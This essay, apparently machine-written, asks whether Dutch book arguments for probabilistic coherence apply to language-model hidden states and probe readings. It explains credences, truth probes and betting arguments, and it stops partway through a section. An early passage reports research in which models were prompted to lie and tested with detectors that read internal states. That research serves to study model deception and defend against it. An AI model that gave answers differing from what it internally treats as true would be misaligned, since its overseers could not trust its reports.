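# Whether Dutch book and accuracy-dominance arguments for coherence apply to neural network internals

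## What does it mean to say that a network's hidden states contain coherent credences?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Most people have a high credence that Paris is in France and a middling one that it will rain next Tuesday. Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent's credences are coherent, a view called probabilism. Its defenders rely mainly on two arguments. The first is that incoherent credences expose their holder to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The second is that for any incoherent credences, there is a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out.

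Researchers have since applied the rule to large language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict how a passage continues. While processing a sentence, such a network computes lists of numbers, and some of those numbers may track whether the sentence is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed finding these numbers by looking for consistency. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a quantity that tracks truth should be high for one and low for the other. The method relies on the inference that, because rational credences are coherent, a feature of the network that yields coherent numbers is a good candidate for the network's credence. Philosophers and computer scientists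 still dispute this inference.

This question matters in practice for models whose answers differ from what they internally treat as true, which nobody can yet detect reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which use a model's internal numbers. Cooney prompted 31 openly downloadable models to lie, and all four detectors did better on the more capable models. But on 13 models whose hidden beliefs Cooney had verified in their written reasoning, every detector that relied on internal numbers or output probabilities did much worse. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

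### Propositions and the axioms

A proposition is the content that a sentence expresses, which can be true or false. "Lisbon is south of Madrid" and "Madrid is north of Lisbon" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A credence is the strength of a belief in a proposition, which is different from a belief about probabilities. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France from believing that there is a 99 per cent chance that Paris is in France.

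For a finite set of propositions, the probability axioms amount to three rules. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) summarises them as the requirement that probabilities be non-negative, normalised and additive. This means that no proposition gets a number below 0, a proposition that must be true gets exactly 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate numbers.

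Let A be the proposition that Lisbon is south of Madrid. A and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be, so the rules give

cr(A) + cr(not-A) = cr(A or not-A) = 1,

where cr stands for credence. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in A is coherent only if their credence in not-A is 0.1.

To handle conjunctions, let B be the proposition that Lisbon has more inhabitants than Porto. There are four possible cases: A and B are both true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, call such cases atoms, the most specific outcomes that can be described using the propositions under discussion. A set of credences is coherent if the atoms can be given nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so that each credence equals the total weight of the atoms in which its proposition is true.

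Suppose the credences are 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B. A credence of 0.8 in "A and B" is then too high, because it leaves 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 for the case in which only B is true. A credence of 0.5 is too low. It puts 0.4 on "only A" and 0.2 on "only B", which together with the 0.5 makes 1.1 and leaves −0.1 for "neither". Anything from 0.6 to 0.7 will do. In general,

max(0, cr(A) + cr(B) − 1) ≤ cr(A and B) ≤ min(cr(A), cr(B)).

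The person who puts 0.8 on the conjunction may still have credences in A and not-A that sum to 1, and likewise for B and for the conjunction, so a researcher who checked only negations would find nothing wrong. Coherence is a property of a whole set of credences, and the result of a test depends on which propositions are in the set. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about their measure of incoherence, which can rise or stay level as they add events but can never fall. They also distinguish coherence from accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent but almost certainly badly wrong.

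### From a prompt to a hidden state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "in" therefore comes to carry information about "New", "Orleans" and "is", while the vector for "New" carries no information about the words after it. These intermediate vectors are the network's hidden states.

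The model uses the last token's vector from the last layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then rescales the scores into next-token probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability here and "banana" a very low one. To write longer text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the computation again.

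Developers train these models in two phases. In pre-training, they adjust the network's parameters so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next in a large body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further so that the network tends to give answers people want, often by having users rate several responses to the same prompt.

### What a probe does

A feature here is a direction or other property of hidden states that varies with some property of the input. Herrmann and Levinstein picture a toy network whose hidden states have only two numbers each, so every sentence can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. If the dots for true sentences gather on one side and the dots for false sentences on the other, the direction from the false side to the true side is a candidate truth feature. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so nobody can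 spot such a direction by eye.

Researchers therefore use a probe, a small separate model that takes only the hidden state as input, not the text, and outputs a label or a number. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. This number is the probe reading for the sentence that produced the hidden state.

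The probe's weights can come from training on labelled examples. Levinstein and Herrmann describe feeding the model statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false), collecting the last token's hidden state from a late layer, and adjusting the probe until its outputs are close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. They use the last token because only its hidden state has received information from the entire sentence.

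Burns and colleagues found a way to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, answers each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe on the two hidden states. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two readings, training minimises

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the readings for a statement and its negation sum to 1, as the axioms require. The other term penalises a probe that returns 0.5 for everything, which would also make the left-hand term zero. Across five models and ten datasets, these probes classified 71.2 per cent of the examples correctly on average, against 67.2 per cent for the strongest baseline that used no labels. That is a respectable result for a method with no access to the answers, except that Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways round and kept the better figure, because the formula doesn't determine whether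 a high reading means "true" or "false".

Comparing a statement with its negation is the smallest test of coherence. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) sketches a larger test, which uses probes at several layers to search for functions of the hidden state that obey the laws of probability. Its training formula covers any number of related events, with several phrasings of each.

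### Three kinds of number

Researchers can test a language model for coherence using its next-token probabilities, the probabilities it states in its answers, or the readings of a probe. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) defines credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. By that definition, a number can be considered a credence only if it attaches to a proposition, and the three kinds of numbers differ a good deal in whether and how they do.

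Next-token probabilities attach to tokens. A probability of 0.9 for "Louisiana" after "New Orleans is in" is an estimate of how a text will go on, and "Louisiana" by itself is neither true nor false. Hofweber and colleagues propose a conversion. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting ("yes", "sure", "yeah"), do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and define

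cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to assenting to p, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent keeps evasive replies from lowering the credence. The credences can still be incoherent, because the credence in not-p comes from a separate question with its own distribution over replies. Hofweber and colleagues restrict the proposal to the beliefs that a model reveals when it answers, and accept that it fails for models that have learned to lie, which are the models for which people most want to examine hidden states instead of answers.

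Stated probabilities look more promising, because the question names an event and the answer is a number for it. Andrews and Sarkar asked language models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within various ranges, measured in standard deviations. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for the two ranges together. The first two sum to 0.7833, so the answers violate additivity by more than three percentage points. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not match any "true" beliefs.

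A model's stated probabilities may also attach to the words that describe an event rather than to the event itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test for this. If two descriptions of the same event get different numbers, there is no single function from events to numbers for the probability axioms to constrain.

The same doubt applies to probe readings. A probe takes the hidden state for one sentence, so its reading applies first to that sentence as worded. "Lisbon is south of Madrid" and "Madrid is north of Lisbon" produce different hidden states and may produce different readings. Stated probabilities and probe readings are therefore numbers for sentences, and they count as numbers for propositions only to the extent that they stay the same when the sentence is reworded.

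Researchers already treat probe readings as degrees of belief. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) train probes on 12 language models to divide a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "neither". They say the model believes a statement if "true" gets the largest share, disbelieves it if "false" does and suspends judgement if "neither" does. They treat the share for "true" as the model's probability for the statement. Since "neither" can also take a share, the shares for "true" and "false" need not sum to 1, so the researchers test for coherence with a three-valued version of probability theory.

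Even a reading that survived every rewording could fail to be the network's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a person who forecasts stock prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are excellent and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his opinions. Similarly, training a probe on labels makes its readings more accurate without changing the network, so the readings may draw on the network's hidden states without being its credences. The method of Burns and colleagues also pushes the probe towards extreme readings, however uncertain the network may be. Under their formula, readings of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation incur a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur a loss of 0.0001, although both pairs are coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore think such a probe could at best reveal what a model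 believes outright, not its degrees of belief.

### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for reasonably calling an internal representation belief-like. Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Coherence means that the decoded attitudes fit together as beliefs should, across a rich range of sentences. Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, works across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model tends to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, to produce its output.

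The coherence requirement contains more than the axioms. For degrees of belief it has three parts:

- The numbers obey the probability axioms.
- Sentences with the same content get the same number. The two sentences about Lisbon and Madrid have to agree, although no rule of logic turns one into the other and a reader needs to know what "north" and "south" mean.
- The method of measurement also works on logical combinations. If it gives a number for "Paris is in France" and another for "Proust was a French author", it must give one for the sentence that joins them with "and".

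The last part, which Herrmann and Levinstein call richness, matters because a probe that worked only on simple sentences could never break the rule for conjunctions. All four requirements are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein do not expect perfect coherence from a language model any more than from a person.

### Two questions

Herrmann and Levinstein support the coherence requirement partly by citing the philosophical literature on why rational credences are coherent. That literature is about agents, mostly imagined as people who bet or care about being right, which raises the question of whether its arguments apply to a feature inside a neural network. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish violating a norm from not being subject to it. A person with contradictory beliefs violates a norm of rationality, whereas a toaster isn't subject to any. An incoherent set of probe readings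 might be a defect in the network, or the norm of coherence might not apply to the network at all.

Suppose the arguments do not reach hidden features. It would still be possible to use coherence to identify credences, much as a doctor can use a rash to identify measles without thinking that measles ought to cause one. This second question is about evidence, and the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows what the answer depends on. Before the test a researcher has some odds that a given feature is the network's credence. If its readings turn out to be coherent, the researcher should multiply those odds by

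P(coherent | credence) / P(coherent | not credence).

Passing a coherence test is evidence that a feature is a credence to the extent that genuine credences are more likely to pass than other features are. The arguments for coherence bear only loosely on how often genuine credences pass, since an agent can fall short of a norm that applies to it. Burns and colleagues' claim that few other features are consistent in the way truth is concerns how often other features pass. If, for illustration, nine in ten genuine credences and one in a hundred other features would pass, a pass would multiply the odds that a feature is a credence by 90. If half of the other features would pass, it would multiply the odds by only 1.8, which is weak evidence.

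## How does the Dutch book argument work, and what does it assume about the bettor?

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. A ticket that pays one dollar if it rains seems to them worth 60 cents, and so does a ticket that pays one dollar if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells them both tickets, they pay $1.20 and get back exactly $1.00, whatever the weather. They have lost 20 cents on two one-dollar bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked. (The stake is the amount that a winning ticket pays.)

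A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, each priced at the bettor's own credences, that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the bettor for 80 cents and collect a dollar, rain or shine. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this possibility in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later built a theory of probability around it.

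### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem states that if a set of credences over finitely many events is incoherent, there is a Dutch book against it. The converse states that if such credences are coherent, no finite set of bets priced at those credences is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse independently in 1955.

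To prove the theorem, we can show how to construct a sure loss for someone who violates each axiom. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth will sell a one-dollar ticket on it for 90 cents and is then certain to owe the dollar. Someone with a credence of −0.1 in a proposition will pay a buyer 10 cents to take a ticket on it, so they lose money even if the ticket turns out to be worthless.

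For additivity, suppose two horses, Comet and Duke, run in the same race. A bettor has a credence of 0.3 that Comet wins, 0.2 that Duke wins and 0.6 that one of the two wins. The bookmaker sells the bettor a ticket on "Comet or Duke" for 60 cents and buys from the bettor one ticket on Comet and one on Duke for 50 cents in total. If either horse wins, the bettor collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The bettor loses 10 cents in every case.

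These recipes are enough when the bettor has a credence in every logical combination of the events, but the theorem also covers sets of credences that leave some combinations out. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in "A and B" but 0.7 in B will buy a ticket on the conjunction for 80 cents and sell a ticket on B for 70. Whenever the conjunction is true, B is also true, so they owe a payout on the second ticket whenever they collect one on the first, and they lose at least 10 cents.

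Conversely, if credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at the bettor's own prices loses money in every outcome. Coherent credences can be reproduced by weights on the atoms, the most specific outcomes. For a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The ticket on rain gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 if it doesn't, so its weighted average gain is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. Every ticket bought or sold at the bettor's own price averages zero, and so does any finite set of them. A set that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average.

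### How much can a bookmaker guarantee?

Some incoherent credences are worse than others, and the bookmaker's profit offers a way to measure how much worse. Andrews and Sarkar set the problem up as follows. Let pᵢ be the credence in event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i is true in atom j and 0 if it is false. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, positive to buy the ticket from the bettor and negative to sell it. A ticket with stake bᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens, so the bookmaker's profit in atom j is

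Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The bookmaker wants the largest profit t that is safe in every atom:

maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every atom j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the cap on total stakes, the bookmaker could double the profit by doubling every bet. Maximizing the profit under this cap is a linear program, a problem that maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly.

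In the rain example, the bookmaker sells tickets with a total stake of one dollar, x of it on rain and 1 − x on dry weather. The sales bring in 60 cents however the bookmaker splits the stake. The profit in dollars is 0.6 − x if it rains and 0.6 − (1 − x) = x − 0.4 if it doesn't. The smaller of the two profits is largest when x is a half, and then both are 0.10.

Andrews and Sarkar also prove that this maximum has a second meaning. It equals the largest single gap between the bettor's credences and the nearest coherent ones, where "nearest" means that the largest gap is as small as possible:

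largest guaranteed profit per unit stake = min over coherent q of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

To see why, take any coherent numbers q and the weights on atoms that produce them. The bookmaker's average profit under those weights is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ). A guaranteed profit can't exceed this average, and the average can't exceed the largest gap |qᵢ − pᵢ|, because the stakes total at most 1. Each coherent q therefore gives an upper bound on the guaranteed profit. The bookmaker can always achieve the lowest of these bounds, by the minimax theorem, a standard result about zero-sum games.

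For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5 leaves two gaps of 0.10, so the ceiling is 10 cents, which the bookmaker reaches by selling half a ticket of each kind. Every other coherent pair leaves a larger gap. The pair 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, matches one credence exactly but misses the other by 0.20. (The pair 0.5 and 0.5 is also more accurate, with a Brier score, the sum of squared errors, of 0.50 against 0.52 in either kind of weather.)

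The profit per dollar depends on how far the credences are from adding up and how many tickets the bookmaker needs. The credences about Comet and Duke break additivity by 0.10, but exploiting them takes three tickets, so the guaranteed profit is only about 3.3 cents per dollar staked.

### From the theorem to the norm

Nothing so far is about rationality. The theorem is a fact about numbers used as prices, and it would hold for prices that a vending machine picked at random. To conclude that a person's credences ought to be coherent, philosophers have to connect the prices to the person. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes the usual strategy as judging attitudes by their consequences: incoherent credences are irrational because they lead to bad choices. In its practical form, the argument needs five premises:

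- A credence of q in a proposition makes q dollars the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the proposition is true.
- The bettor will buy or sell at that price, whichever the bookmaker wants.
- Bets that are fair one at a time are fair as a package.
- The bettor values money linearly, so that two dollars are exactly twice as good as one.
- A sure loss is bad for the bettor, and being open to one is a fault.

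A person's credence in a proposition may not match the price they should pay for a ticket on it if buying the ticket would affect whether the proposition is true. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that a person may be confident of a proposition that they would make false by betting on it. For example, someone who is nearly sure that they will buy nothing today should not pay 95 cents for a ticket on that proposition.

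The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less contrived case from logic, in which a person must post a betting price on a formula they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes them to a sure loss. They may do better to guess and post 0 or 1, even though a middling credence reflects their evidence better. So the best price to post can differ from the most reasonable credence.

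The argument also assumes that the bettor will take either side of any bet, but people can refuse. Defenders of the argument have therefore imagined forced betting, in which the bettor must post prices and an opponent then chooses the size and direction of the bets. Even then, incoherent prices don't guarantee a loss, because the opponent might choose the direction that enriches the bettor, or might miss an incoherence that depends on very complicated logic. The loss follows if the opponent is also competent and wants to profit. Hardly anyone is ever in this situation, and even there the argument shows only that people should post coherent prices.

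### When are two fair bets fair together?

The premise about packages is easy to overlook because each bet looks reasonable on its own. After the first purchase, the rain bettor holds a ticket on rain that cost 60 cents and stands to gain 40 cents or lose 60. Paying another 60 cents for the ticket on dry weather would turn that gamble into a certain loss of 20 cents. A bettor who considers both tickets together can decline the second without changing either credence.

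Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, locates the gap exactly. Write V for the value that a bettor puts on a bet. If p and q can't both be true, the argument needs

V(bet on p) + V(bet on q) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "p or q").

The right-hand equality is hard to deny, because the two bets together pay the same amounts in the same circumstances as the single bet on "p or q". The left-hand equality is easier to dispute, because the value of a combination of goods need not be the sum of their separate values. Armendt takes this objection from the philosopher Frederic Schick.

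Armendt gives the example of a man with two dollars who needs one for the bus and would rather have six for a cab. He would risk a dollar to win six if a die shows a 6, and he would accept the same bet on a 5. But he won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk home. His credences about the die are fine, but the value of money isn't linear for him, since his last dollar is worth much more than the one before it.

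One remedy is to pay the bets in units of value instead of dollars. This removes the bus fare problem but requires a way to measure value on a numerical scale. Theories that provide one usually start from axioms about rational preference and derive coherent credences from them. Armendt acknowledges that many philosophers think this makes the betting argument unnecessary.

Armendt tries to make the argument with only a rough measure of value. Someone who still refuses the package because two losses together feel more than twice as bad as one should also object to doubling a single bet, and so should already have rejected the assumption that a credence corresponds to the same odds at every stake. Armendt thinks this assumption is natural because how strongly I believe there will be a storm tomorrow shouldn't depend on whether I am worried about my boat or my umbrella, though how carefully I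 act on the belief may. Armendt concedes that this reply covers people who value the package at less than its parts but not those who value it at more, such as people who buy one broad insurance policy when two narrow ones would cost less. The premise about packages is therefore an assumption about the bettor that doesn't follow from consistency alone.

### Sure losses and sure gains

Even if all of that is settled and incoherent credences do expose their holder to a sure loss, this is a reason to obey the axioms only if doing so removes the exposure. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, that coherent credences do not expose their holder to a sure loss.

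Whether the converse holds, so that a coherent bettor can't be made to lose for sure, depends on what counts as "coherent" and as a sure loss. If coherence requires certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, a coherent person can still give a credence below 1 to "nothing is both red and green all over", and a bookmaker can always profit from that. Someone who is certain of all necessary truths will still lose for sure if they bet against something everybody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to rule out such cases, such as counting only losses that don't depend on contingent facts.

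The philosopher Alan Hájek raised a more basic objection. If the price of a bet is fair, it is fair to both the buyer and the seller. In the rain example, if the bookmaker buys the two tickets instead of selling them, the bettor receives $1.20 and pays out $1.00, a sure gain of 20 cents from bets that the bettor regards as fair. Swapping the two parties turns any Dutch book into a sure gain for the bettor, which Hájek called a Czech book. Coherent bettors can never make such a gain from bets they regard as fair. If a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to break them.

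Hájek repairs the argument by restating the theorem for bets that are fair or favourable to the bettor, since anyone willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket is willing to pay 40. Incoherent bettors still face a Dutch book because fair bets are still allowed, and coherent bettors still avoid one because the bets they consider fair or favourable have an average payoff of zero or more by their own credences. Coherent bettors can now make sure gains, as incoherent bettors can, so only the possibility of a sure loss separates the two groups. For example, someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will buy both rain tickets at 40 cents each, paying 80 cents for a certain dollar.

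The restated theorem shows that coherence has an advantage, but that advantage may not matter in practice. An incoherent person might never meet a clever bookmaker, or might meet only generous ones. If incoherence is always irrational, the reason must be something other than the risk of losing money.

### An inconsistency instead of a loss

Ramsey had already suggested a different reason. The choices of a person with incoherent credences would depend on how the options were offered, "which would be absurd", and Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only after making this point. Brian Skyrms developed the point into an interpretation on which the laws of probability are conditions for valuing betting arrangements consistently, however they are described. On this reading, the Dutch book is an illustration, or in Armendt's word a drama, of a fault that Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency,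 which means giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time.

The rain bettor's two tickets together pay exactly one dollar in every possible outcome, so owning them is the same as owning a dollar. Yet the bettor values the tickets at $1.20 and the dollar at $1.00. These valuations are inconsistent even if the bettor never meets a bookmaker, so the objections that bookmakers are rare and that people can refuse to bet no longer apply.

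The fit is not perfect. A credence above 1 amounts to paying more for a ticket than it could ever return, which is foolish, but Armendt grants that the mistake may involve more than valuing one thing in two different ways. The argument also still depends on the premise about packages, because the pair of tickets comes to $1.20 only if its value is the sum of the separate values.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, thinks this reading is still wrong to locate the fault in the bettor's preferences. Treating incoherent credences as inconsistent preferences makes sense if credences are betting preferences, or at least include them. Ramsey and de Finetti defined credences that way, but Christensen thinks few philosophers would now define a psychological state by a single method of measuring it. A subtler theory might identify a belief by all its typical causes and effects.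 A strong belief in P should then bring with it both a strong belief in "P or Q" and a preference for prizes that depend on P. The whole discussion assumes that people can believe P strongly without believing "P or Q" strongly. There is no good reason to deny that they can also lack the matching preference, so a person with incoherent credences may have consistent preferences.

Christensen then imagines agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", its beliefs would surely be flawed. It seems strained to say that the flaw lies in how the agent would bet if it came to have preferences.

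His alternative is about which bets an agent's credences justify, rather than which bets the agent prefers. A credence of two-thirds in a proposition "sanctions as fair" a bet at two to one, meaning that, other things being equal, an agent with that credence ought to judge the bet fair. The agent need not want to bet, and might have good reasons not to. If anyone can work out how to turn a set of odds into a sure loss without looking at the world, there is something wrong with the odds, and with any one set of beliefs that sanctions them all as fair.

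One objection is that this link between credences and odds comes from expected utility theory, which already presupposes coherent credences. Christensen replies that a person could see the link while knowing nothing about the laws of probability. He claims to offer intuitive support, not a proof, for treating the probability axioms as the counterpart of logical consistency for degrees of belief.

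Colin Howson and Allan Franklin wanted an argument closer to a proof. They held that anyone who has a credence implicitly claims that certain odds are fair, so a person with incoherent credences is committed to claims that contradict each other. Christensen objects that a person can have a credence without making a claim about betting, or make the claim without having the credence. *Dutch Book Argument in favor of Probabilism?* concludes that none of these defenses succeeds, because Armendt and Christensen leave the original problems unsolved and Howson's version doesn't support probabilism.

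Even if one of the attempts to rescue the argument succeeds, it only removes the need for anyone to place bets or lose money. Armendt still assumes an agent whose beliefs guide its choices, and he says that a critic who denies there are any such beliefs has rejected the subject of the argument before it starts. Christensen assumes less, since his agent can lack preferences altogether, but it must still have beliefs, which make some odds fair for it and others unfair. A number between 0 and 1 doesn't by itself make any odds fair. For example, a hygrometer that reads 0.6 in both the kitchen and the bathroom doesn't sanction any bets, and its readings aren't incoherent.

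## Can a Dutch book be made against a hidden feature?

A bookmaker can only exploit numbers that somebody treats as prices. If a language model answers "0.4" to a question about tomorrow's stock return, we can treat the answer as a price of 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1, and economists have calculated how much a bookmaker could earn from such answers. A probe's readings would serve equally well as prices. A feature is harder to bet against because it is only a direction in a space of hidden states and doesn't come with a price.

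### Betting against stated probabilities

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day stock returns, showing them the stock's last 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four bins, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. An event is any combination of bins except none or all of them, so there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. They asked each question in a fresh session with no access to the others, much as different users would. The sample covered 100 stock-days (each is one stock on one date), and the experiment took 365,100 queries across all its variants.

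In the especially incoherent case mentioned earlier, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring bins and 0.8167 for the two together. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each bin, for 0.7833 / 3 = 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the union, for 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If the return lands in either bin, the bookmaker collects a third of a dollar on that bin's ticket and pays it out on the union ticket. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the bookmaker keeps 0.0111 per dollar staked.

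The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A bettor could have guaranteed a mean profit of $0.002 per dollar staked against it, of which rounding to four decimal places could explain at most $0.00005. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, would have lost $0.199 per dollar. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and Brier score rankings.

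Andrews and Sarkar found that most short, irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. These notes raised the profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against the model, in some cases about tenfold. A note mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent was among the worst. Random variation doesn't explain the incoherence, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single query, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

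This last result is relevant to the premise that individually fair bets are also fair together. GPT-OSS-120B gives almost coherent prices when it receives the whole list at once, but exploitable ones when it receives the questions separately.

The force of a Dutch book also depends on who the bettor is. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in rain, Bob has a credence of 0.6 in dry weather, and both are coherent. A bookmaker who sells each of them a $1 bet for 60 cents makes 20 cents for certain, though neither has made a mistake. If a model's separate sessions are separate bettors, a book against its answers may be no more evidence of a mistake than this one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give some reason to treat sessions as separate bettors. They had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each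 piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. I think this defence is weak for GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns, though, because its sessions, unlike Ann and Bob, nearly always agree on the same question. The incoherence therefore lies in a pattern of answers that the sessions share.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests handling this problem by giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role. This is part of a larger proposal to use the Dutch book theorem for evaluation and training. A developer generates events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for their probabilities, computes the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against those probabilities, and uses it as a penalty. Giving different probabilities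 to two descriptions of the same event also counts against the model.

The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so Andrews and Sarkar could score forecasts for a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead. They found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. Because the theorem's converse also holds, a guaranteed profit of zero means that no further test of coherence on the same answers could find a fault. Andrews says that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour, since a coherent model can have absurd probabilities or bad goals.

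Nobody trades at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar use "profit" only as a measure of incoherence. They have made a Dutch book against a list of answers, which may or may not match the model's beliefs.

### Who loses money on a probe's readings?

The same linear program works on probe readings. Suppose a firm trains a probe on an open model's hidden states and posts the readings as prices on a prediction market. The probe gives 0.7 for "the bridge will open by June" and 0.5 for "the bridge will not open by June". A trader sells the firm both tickets for $1.20 and later pays out $1.00, whichever is true. The firm, not the network, loses the 20 cents, and the network will still compute the same hidden states for these sentences.

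The firm can also stop the loss without changing the network. If it averages 0.7 with 1 − 0.5, it gets 0.6 for an opening by June, which leaves 0.4 for no opening. Some researchers build a similar correction into their method. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train separate probes for a model's position in a maze, whether it holds a key and whether a door is open. They multiply the readings together and rescale the results so that the probabilities of the possible situations sum to 1. No bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the final numbers, but the researchers' arithmetic would make them coherent whatever the hidden states were like.

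So the norm applies to whoever uses the probe. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, gives a practical reason to take it seriously. It may be rational to refuse to let strangers choose their side of a bet after hearing your price. But someone who deploys a system vulnerable to this game should make sure that none of its users face a decision with the same structure, especially if an adversary could set one up. Farquhar suspects that obeying the probability axioms is easier than proving that no such situation will arise. This gives the firm a good reason to correct its prices, whether they come from a neural network or any other source.

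### A feature has no scale of its own

Without the firm and its price list, there is only a direction in the hidden states. A probe maps positions along that direction to numbers between 0 and 1, and the probe's weights determine how steep the mapping is.

Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race, and a probe reads 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the sentences "Horse A will win," "Horse B will win" and "Horse C will win." These readings are coherent because they sum to 1. The log-odds of a reading p are log(p / (1 − p)), so the three log-odds are 0, −0.85 and −1.39. If a researcher halves the probe's weights and constant, the log-odds halve to 0, −0.42 and −0.69. The readings become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which sum to 1.23. If a bookmaker sells a ticket on each horse at these prices, and each ticket pays $1 if its horse wins, the bookmaker is certain to make 23 cents.

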